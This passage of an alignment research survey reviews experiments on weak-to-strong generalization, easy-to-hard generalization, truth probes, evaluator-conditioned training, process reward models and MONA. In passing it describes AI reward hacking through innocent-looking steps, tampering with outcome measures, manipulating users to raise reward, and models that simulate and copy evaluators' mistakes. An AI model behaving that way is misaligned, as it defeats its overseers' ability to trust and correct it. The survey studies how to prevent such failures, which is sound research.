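In the 2023 experiments, large students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than small students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspect that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit. They warn that human errors may be easier to reproduce, because a model trained on human writing has had extensive practice at predicting what people think. Results with small supervisors may therefore be too optimistic.

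"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests how much the kind of error matters by creating sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student could ignore them and often became much more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes all fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned the pattern. In the most extreme version, each question included the supervisor's verdict, so the student could simply copy it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

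Those figures are the closest these experiments come to measuring what happens when training can easily produce a human simulator. In practice, the question wouldn't contain the labeller's opinion, so a student model trained on human labels would have to infer it. But the better models get at inferring it, the closer they come to the extreme case.

The student copied some of the supervisor's errors even with ordinary weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned those errors. Finding the peak requires the correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest.

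Burns and colleagues also point out that the students' pretraining data contained human answers to many questions like those in the tests. Knowledge beyond human ability wouldn't appear in that data and might be harder to elicit. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a classifier built on a newer vision model pretrained on unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. So, at least for recognising objects, the effect doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers in pretraining.

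The paper lists further assumptions behind the larger plan this research was meant to serve. Pretrained models must not already be deceptive. The concept people want, such as honesty, must come naturally to the model. The first systems able to do alignment research must be only moderately superhuman, perhaps no more than four orders of magnitude above their supervisor in effective computation.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

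In the original set-up, the supervisor learns from the same kind of data it later labels. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with different scanners doesn't have that advantage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor, giving a negative PGR, for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

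Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors, which stand in for annotators with different backgrounds. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts both the student and the weight given to each supervisor's labels. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the student received no information about which one that was. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on aligning a model with preferences.

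The method exploits the large differences in accuracy among supervisors on unfamiliar data. If they all make the same mistake, the combined label is wrong under any weighting, and the opening phase trains the strong model on that mistake as an easy example. Experiments with models that differ mainly in their random starting values can show how the weighting works, but not how often a group of human experts would all make the same mistake.

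### Cleaning up the labels

Another approach is to improve the labels before the student learns from them. In *label refinement*, the strong model sees several questions with weak labels and writes a new label for each question. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, this method leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Training directly on weak labels has the same problem.

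Somerstep and colleagues assume that a model answers by choosing among hidden "concepts", such as different ways of approaching a task, and that alignment changes only how often it uses each one. During refinement, the model has to infer the right concept from weakly labelled examples. If those examples lead it to the wrong concept one time in ten, about a tenth of the new labels will follow that concept, and refining another million questions the same way won't change the proportion. They also describe an idealised procedure that converges on the right answer, but say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The result applies to their model of the problem, and other theoretical work with different assumptions finds that weak training succeeds.

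Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use weak labels only where the strong model seems to need them. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. It trains on its own answer if that probability is above 0.8, and on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions, if it is below. The table gives PGR for a strong model with 14 billion parameters.

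| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science questions (SciQ) | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | Reading, yes or no (BoolQ) | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Science questions | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Reading, yes or no | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
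| Qwen-1.8B | Everyday situations | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The gains leave most of the gap open on two of the three datasets. They also depend on correct labels from elsewhere, because the model learns to recognise what it knows by training on other datasets that have an answer key. Lang and colleagues print six examples, which they present as easier and harder questions. The three with scores of 99.6% all propose a correct answer, and the three with scores near 13% all propose a wrong one that sounds right, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. The estimate of what the model knows may therefore partly reflect whether the proposed answer is true, though six examples are too few to settle this.

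In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a probe on the weak model's activations to predict whether its answer is right, again using a dataset with correct labels. The probe then scores the weak labels on new data, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores. On general knowledge, 98% of the selected labels were correct, but on one set of mathematics problems only 69% were. Within each row of the table, the three training sets are the same size.

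| Task and student | Weak teacher | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

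These results are much better than those of 2023, and in the chess test with Qwen models the trusted weak labels gave better results than the correct ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues had each student teach the next, the largest reached 48.2%. The method doesn't always close the gap (see the last row), and in mathematics randomly chosen weak labels did nearly as well as trusted ones. The filter also favours easy puzzles. Choosing random puzzles of matching difficulty reproduced part of the benefit for small students but not for large ones.

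The probe worked on new datasets in a familiar format, such as other multiple-choice tests, but deteriorated when the format changed. For the chess results, its training puzzles came from the same collection as the ones it filtered. A user who wants to limit the share of wrong labels also needs some correct labels for the task in question. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked labels above some cut-off is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share is no higher than

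$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 5% of the checked labels wrong, the limit is 8.9% after 1,000 checks but 13.7% after 200. The formula applies to a single cut-off chosen in advance, so trying many and keeping the best one requires a correction. Checking a sample is far less work than labelling everything, but each check has to be right, so the checkers must be able to judge the answers.

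### Why PGR needs a trusted grader

All of these comparisons use an answer key. To see what a flawed one would do, take 100 questions of which the supervisor gets 60 right, the student 75 and the ceiling 90. The true PGR is 0.5. Now suppose the grader shares the supervisor's mistake on 10 questions that the student and ceiling both get right. The supervisor gains 10 marks and the others lose 10 each:

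$$\text{PGR} = \frac{65 - 70}{80 - 70} = -0.5$$

A student that recovered half the gap now appears to do worse than its supervisor. If the grader made exactly the same mistakes as the supervisor, the supervisor would score 100 and no student could beat it. A developer who picked methods by such scores would choose the ones that reproduced human errors most closely.

Grading mistakes unrelated to the models are much less harmful. If the grader marks a random 10% of yes-or-no answers the wrong way round, a score of $s$ becomes $0.8s + 10$ on average. The three scores become 58, 70 and 82, and the PGR is still 12/24 = 0.5. A small sample would make the PGR noisier without pushing it in either direction. So it matters which models' mistakes a grader shares, as well as how many it makes.

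Even in chess, the answer key can be wrong. In experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, some of the moves that passed the filter were wrong according to the puzzle dataset, but Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rated many of them above the dataset's "best" move. Replacing them with the dataset's moves made the students slightly worse at every size tested. The researchers could discover these errors because Stockfish is independent of the dataset and more accurate. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their preference experiments, and its mistakes are harder to check.

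PGR can also be high because the student was already good at the task before it was trained on the labels. In the general-knowledge row above, the untrained student scored 79.4%, while its teacher scored 52.6%. PGR measures improvement from the teacher's score, so this student had recovered 78% of the gap before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. The problem probably affects some of the 2023 language results too, since on many of those tasks the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after full training.

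Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a way to estimate the student's improvement without an answer key. In their theory, the improvement is determined by the student's *misfit*, which is how far its answers remain from the weak labels after training. A developer could measure misfit directly and use it to choose between supervisors. But disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees on 25. If the student is right on 20 of those, it scores 75, but if it is right on only 5, it scores 45. The theory's assumptions about how the models relate to the task rule out the second case, and someone would have to judge whether those assumptions hold for a real model.

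Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half the language datasets until the end. EleutherAI concludes that successful generalization must still be verified with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### From small models to people

The experiments show that a student model can outperform its supervisor despite errors in the supervisor's labels. This can happen if the student is capable and already represents the right concept, and the supervisor's errors are hard to predict. Experiments that use small models in place of human supervisors can't establish whether human errors are hard to predict.

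Burns and colleagues propose having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for a strong model, to see whether the results resemble those with labels from small models. In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues still listed noisy human labels as future work. Some experiments on other questions have trained models on human labels. The Alpaca test of internal coherence maximization trained one model on individual people's labels, but PGR can't be calculated without those people's own score. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on human verdicts, but the missing text in that experiment makes it a poor guide to what human labels can do.

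The test on blog posts already has nearly everything needed to measure performance gap recovered (PGR) for real human mistakes: people's guesses, a model trained on the true answers, and a ground truth that doesn't depend on the guessers. The remaining step is to train a model on those people's guesses and score it against the bloggers' statements.

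## Experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones

Developers can avoid training a model on wrong labels by using only questions that people answer reliably and relying on the model to generalize to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. Weak-to-strong training also uses hard questions, many of which have wrong labels. A model trained only on easy questions has no such errors to copy, but if it learns a rule that works on easy questions and fails on hard ones, nothing in its training corrects it.

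### How much easy examples recover

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model. They sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how badly smaller models predicted the answer. The model did worse on harder questions by nearly all of these measures, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so there was no single scale from easy to hard.

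The researchers then tested the model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. They calculated the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

If the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 59% with easy ones, the SGR is 9/10, or 90%. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the model's own score without training as its baseline.

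In the main experiments, the "training" consisted of eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
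| Word problems (GSM8K) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues summarise this as 70% to 100% of the gap, but only the estimates for school science are precise. The StrategyQA result is consistent with easy examples having no benefit. The margins of error are wide partly because examples of any kind often helped only modestly. Across all the MMLU questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. Dividing by a gap that small magnifies any noise in the scores.

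The widest distance they tested was from third-grade science to college science and mathematics. Third-grade examples recovered 57% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples. Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so it must have known the material already. The researchers agree that the examples mostly elicit existing knowledge. They found that the question format alone didn't explain the gain, but they couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

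### Judging solutions to harder problems

A model may be able to recognise a good solution to a problem that it can't reliably solve. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1–3, then used the reward models to score attempts at problems of all levels.

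One use of the scores was *weighted voting*, in which the model writes many solutions and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted according to its score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model with human supervision only on the easy levels reached 52.5% on the full test of 500 problems, using weighted voting over 1,024 solutions.

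They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The two datasets in the table contain different worked solutions.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions from PRM800K | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Easy solutions from MetaMath | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
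| Solutions at all levels from MetaMath | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The fourth row did better than the fifth, so easy supervision with a good judge can beat supervision at every level. But most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on the easy problems. The test has roughly 260 hard problems, so the gains of 2.7 and 1.1 percentage points amount to about seven and three problems. The weighted voting results are better evidence that the judge still works on hard problems.

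Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They used a reward model trained on introductory exercises to pick the best of a 34-billion-parameter model's 16 attempts at each problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from 0% to 3%.

The answers to the hard problems had some influence on the mathematics results, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on 500 validation problems covering all five difficulty levels. A developer whose hard problems have no known answers couldn't choose models this way.

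### Where the generalization fails

Later work has been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability $\theta_j$ of each test-taker and the difficulty $\beta_i$ of each question together:

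$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

The researchers divided each benchmark into ten groups of increasing difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest tenth helped with nearby groups, but performance degraded quickly on the harder half. When the test group was far enough in difficulty from the training group, models sometimes did worse than before training. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

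"Easy" here means easy for language models, so this result contradicts the 2024 one less directly than it seems to. Human measures of difficulty mostly had little or no correlation with the models' results. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, correlated at 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but at −0.08 on the competition problems. Supervision depends on which questions people can label, and some of those are among the hardest for models.

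The training method may also explain part of the failure. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters on a single group, which for GSM8K has only about 130 questions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on longer, harder versions of them with every method tested except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. This is worrying for tasks beyond human ability, which may differ from the training cases in form as well as length.

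In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on more complicated ones. They report that probes trained on single facts work on combined statements and question answering. In the most capable model they tested, probes trained on positive statements worked on negated ones for all six topics; in the weakest, they worked for none. This trend is hopeful, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC better than guessing as success in these tests of logical form.

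In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made the tasks harder while keeping the underlying facts the same. A probe might be trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and then tested on whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes trained on single facts worked on negations and pairs of facts if the researchers read the right layer of the model. They failed when the model had to count or carry intermediate results through a calculation.

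In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes on layers 4 to 10 separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near zero, meaning they consistently called true statements false and false ones true. Probes on middle layers classified both kinds of statement correctly. A developer with labels only for the simple statements would have seen excellent scores for all of these layers and could not have told which to use.

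Even a probe trained on plain statements can be misled if the new questions have another prominent feature. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, a probe trained on easy cases, which were correctly labeled comparisons of numbers, followed political leaning instead of facts.

### Choosing the easy cases

Someone has to decide which questions are easy, and the labels on those questions have to be right. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels are right. In most of these experiments they are right by construction, because they come from the same kind of answer key as the labels on the hard questions.

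Hase and colleagues relaxed the assumption that labels are correct in one test, where hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. On the MMLU questions, once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, training on easy examples gave better results on the hard test than training on hard examples. This is a good argument for collecting easy labels. But the test varied how many labels were wrong and didn't use the particular mistakes that people tend to agree on.

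Common misconceptions are hard to filter out for this reason. Suppose several people label 1,000 statements. They disagree about 300, and the majority is wrong on 100 of those. They agree about the other 700, but 40 of these are popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Keeping only the labels on which people agree reduces the error rate from 14% to 5.7%, but the remaining errors are all 40 myths. A human simulator fits all 700 labels, including the 40 false ones that a direct translator would contradict.

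Asking people how confident they are has the same weakness, since believers in a myth are usually sure of it. The usual measures of difficulty don't help either. "What causes the seasons?" would count as easy because it is a short question from school science, yet many adults confidently answer that the Earth moves closer to the Sun. To catch such errors, developers need an independent source, such as a measurement, a record or a specialist who doesn't hold the belief. They can check a sample of the "easy" labels against it to estimate how many are wrong. This is manageable in astronomy but much harder for questions where the specialists might share the mistake.

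### Training with a description of the evaluator

Flawed feedback might still be useful if the model knows how it is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator in every training prompt and give feedback that matches the description. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model will learn how the evaluator affects what counts as a good answer, and extrapolate to the better evaluator. An entry to the 2022 contest proposed something similar with increasingly careful judges. Harris, Corra and colleagues describe the evaluator in ordinary language, so the model can also draw on what it already understands about fair or strict evaluators.

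In their arithmetic experiment, a user offers an answer to a one-digit addition and the model replies that it is correct or incorrect. Half the answers are wrong. The prompt includes the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which stands for a number $s$. For a wrong answer, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model says it is incorrect} \\ s & \text{if the model says it is correct} \end{cases}$$

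During training, suggestibility $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompts showed as 33% to 100%. The test prompt showed 0%. For comparison, the researchers trained some models without the percentages and others with percentages that didn't match the rewards.

| Model (Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters) | Share of all problems where it approved a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
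| Trained without percentages | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with mismatched percentages | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with matching percentages | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Since only half the answers were wrong, the first three rows mean that the models approved nearly every answer. The last row is a large improvement on average, but while six of the nine training runs worked well, the other three barely changed the model's tendency to agree.

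The design makes the extrapolation easier than it sounds. Honesty received more reward whenever $s$ was below 1, which was the case in about half the training examples. The model therefore trained on many examples with adequate evaluators and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter one. On average $s$ was 1, so a model that wasn't shown the percentage received as much reward for approving wrong answers as for correcting them, and had little incentive to change. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a strict setting excluded from training.

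In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The test prompt described an "UNBIASED" evaluator who treats all perspectives with equal rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, judged the trained model's answers to paired requests from opposing sides to be even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for both kinds of comparison model. The original model, given the same instruction without this training, scored 82.0%. The researchers point out that it had never seen the biased data, so its score doesn't show whether the method can limit the damage from such data. It also refused more requests. But for a developer who only wanted even-handed answers, using the original model with the instruction would have worked better than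 training it.

In both experiments, people decided what counted as a "better" evaluator. This is harmless for addition, because everyone can check that 3 + 4 is 7. For politics, the standard depended on a one-sentence description of fairness and a marking guide that a model applied. The training descriptions also have to be accurate, and nobody can describe a flaw they haven't noticed. If all the evaluators believe the same myth, no description will distinguish believers from non-believers.

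Harris and colleagues accept that descriptions of how people give feedback will be imperfect, but argue that writing one is easier than giving feedback that fully reflects what one wants. This seems right for known weaknesses such as haste or political bias. They are less sure whether a model will act on the description of a hypothetical evaluator, since it might discount the description and instead produce output that suits the people it predicts will actually judge it.

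### Evidence that would carry over to tasks beyond human ability

Easy-to-hard generalization still relies on trusting people on easy questions, but this is a much weaker assumption than trusting them on everything. The difference matters in practice because people can recheck easy labels, compare them with records and estimate how often they are wrong. They can't do any of this for a proof that nobody can follow.

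Even with correct easy labels, the method works only if the model generalizes from them in the right way, and the easy labels can't test that. The probes that reversed true and false on negated statements, for example, were trained on correct labels.

The "hard" questions in these experiments also can't show whether a model is a direct translator or a simulator of a physics lecturer, because experts know the answers. The two differ only on questions that experts get wrong, so either could achieve an SGR of 97%.

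A more informative experiment would test a model on questions that experts answer confidently but wrongly, where a later measurement or discovery establishes the truth. Researchers would train the model on related questions that people answer correctly, then check whether its answers to the test questions match the truth or the experts' mistakes. The correction would have to appear after the model's pretraining data ends, because otherwise the model could have read it. Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or newer than the pretraining data even for ordinary hard questions.

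Testing many difficulty gaps between training and test questions would also help. Scores for third-grade and eighth-grade examples show that recovery falls, but two points can't show how quickly it will keep falling. If researchers could predict the result at a new gap before measuring it, and the prediction held when the questions changed in form as well as length, they would have some basis for extending it to questions without known answers. They would have to choose the layer, prompt and model version using only easy questions, as a developer without answers to the hard ones would.

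## Annotation studies of process supervision

A reader who can't tell whether a forty-line proof is sound may still be able to tell whether line 12 follows from line 11. Process supervision relies on this by taking its labels from the individual steps of solutions to hard questions, whereas easy-to-hard generalization takes them from easier questions.

### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They start from tasks with no usable result to train on, such as predicting a vaccine's effects decades ahead. People often trust such work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had never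 seen a similar telescope succeed. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could ask whether each study covers people like her, whether it is a randomised trial and how high its risk of bias is. An AI system could answer each of these questions, and a person could check its work without waiting to see what the supplements did.

The other argument is that a capable enough system trained on a measure of results will eventually tamper with the measure if that is the easiest way to raise it, as in the SmartVault example. Stuhlmüller and Byun would rather build systems from components whose roles people understand, and train each component on how well it performs its role.

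Under process supervision, evaluators judge steps instead of results. Someone must also divide the task into steps that make sense individually, and judge whether sound steps add up to a sound whole. Ought hoped AI systems could eventually do the dividing too. The essay concedes that training a whole system on its results nearly always gives a better score on any single measure, so developers will be under pressure to do that instead. One commenter doubted they would resist.

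### How a process reward model works

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. Building one usually involves the following stages:

1. A language model writes many solutions, one step to a line.
2. People label the steps as right or wrong.
3. A second model learns to predict the label of each step from the question and everything written so far.
4. A formula combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution.
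5. The developers use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or as rewards in further training.

A common way to combine the scores is to multiply them. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability that step $k$ is correct, a solution with $K$ steps scores

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

Because the step scores are multiplied, one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution. Adding steps also lowers it, since five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67.

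An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right. It can still give a score after every step, but that score is the chance that the solution will end correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, defines process rewards the same way, as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer. For arithmetic, this is close to asking whether the steps so far are valid. But if an assistant's "correct" outcome is a satisfied customer, a misleading remark could be a bad step and still raise the chance of success.

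### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems with a wrong final number, which a program can check. They also measured *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People judged trace error on 200 solutions from each model.

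The researchers report wrong answers separately from bad reasoning behind right answers, because knowing the right answer makes it easy to filter out the first but not the second. In one example, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model determined which one counted.

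| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
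| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating worked solutions counts as process supervision because the model learns from every line a person wrote. In the first two rows, imitation barely changed how often the model was right, but it reduced the trace error, which is the share of right answers that rested on faulty steps. The size of that reduction is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The trace error fell from 7.9% to 4.8% if only errors noticed by both raters count, and from 31.7% to 18.0% if errors noticed by either rater count.

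Step labels added little to what an outcome reward model could already do. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a valid step than to work out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings a bad step, such as manipulating a user, can improve the measured result.

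The process reward model also wasn't independent of final answers. Its training set was small (1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels), so the researchers started it from the outcome reward model's parameters. Annotators had GSM8K's reference solution beside the model's attempt while they looked for the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. A program then labelled the steps before that mistake correct and all the others incorrect. All the solutions came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and picking out those problems required an answer key.

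### The PRM800K labels

A larger OpenAI study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023), supported process supervision more clearly. It used a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with RLHF and a harder problem set, MATH. The researchers collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and published them as PRM800K.

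Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- *Positive* means that the step is correct and reasonable.
- *Negative* means that it is incorrect or unreasonable.
- *Neutral* marks an ambiguous step, for instance one that is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion.

The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count the steps that received it as good or bad, without asking anyone to label them again.

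Most solutions that a model writes are either sound or obviously wrong, and labelling those does little to improve a reward model. Lightman and colleagues therefore mainly showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. These ended in a wrong answer but got a high rating from the current process reward model, so each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. The researchers retrained the reward model several times while collecting labels, so that annotators kept seeing solutions that its latest version rated too highly. In later tests with smaller models, one label on a solution chosen this way improved the reward model about as much as 2.6 ordinary labels.

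To compare process supervision with outcome supervision, Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first mistake. For a correct solution, both methods then provide the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake. They argue that this also makes the human effort similar, because a labeler without an answer key shows that a solution is wrong by finding its first mistake.

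"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems held out from training. The language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The 5.8-point difference between the reward models is 29 problems. More encouragingly, the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A larger pool gives a reward model more chances to select a convincing but wrong solution, so a weak one should benefit less from it.

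However, the two reward models had different training sets. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large but not selected for hard cases. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and used the large process reward model in place of the annotators. The small models were trained on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step ratings gave the best results at every size of training set. Whole-solution ratings came second, because the large model could mark a solution as wrong when faulty reasoning had reached the right answer. This is good evidence that step labels are more informative, but the labels came from a model far more capable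 than the ones trained on them, whereas people supervising superhuman systems would be less capable than the systems they were training.

The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting.

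OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says process supervision has "an important alignment benefit": it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The study didn't test this. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them. They also scored results by final answers alone, so they did not measure how often the chosen solutions contained faulty steps.

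Both studies therefore depended on known final answers, both to score solutions and to find the ones most worth labelling. On a problem that nobody can solve, annotators could still label steps, but developers couldn't search for convincing solutions with wrong answers or count how many of the chosen solutions were right. They would have to rely on the step labels alone, and neither study measured how well those labels work without an answer key.

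### Rewarding a step without rewarding its results

Scoring every step doesn't stop a model from learning to game the final result. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so training can favour an innocent-looking step because it makes a larger reward possible later. If each step looks acceptable on its own, an overseer who inspects them one at a time may approve a whole sequence that amounts to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

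Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. (Farquhar and Varma also wrote the 2023 critique of contrast-consistent search.) The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training selects the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards,

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

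where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA drops the sum and replaces it with the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

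Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then earns 0.6 points if the tests are thorough and 1 point if they are trivial. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2.0 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step only with the 1 point for correct tests, so it gives the model no reason to change the tests it would have written.

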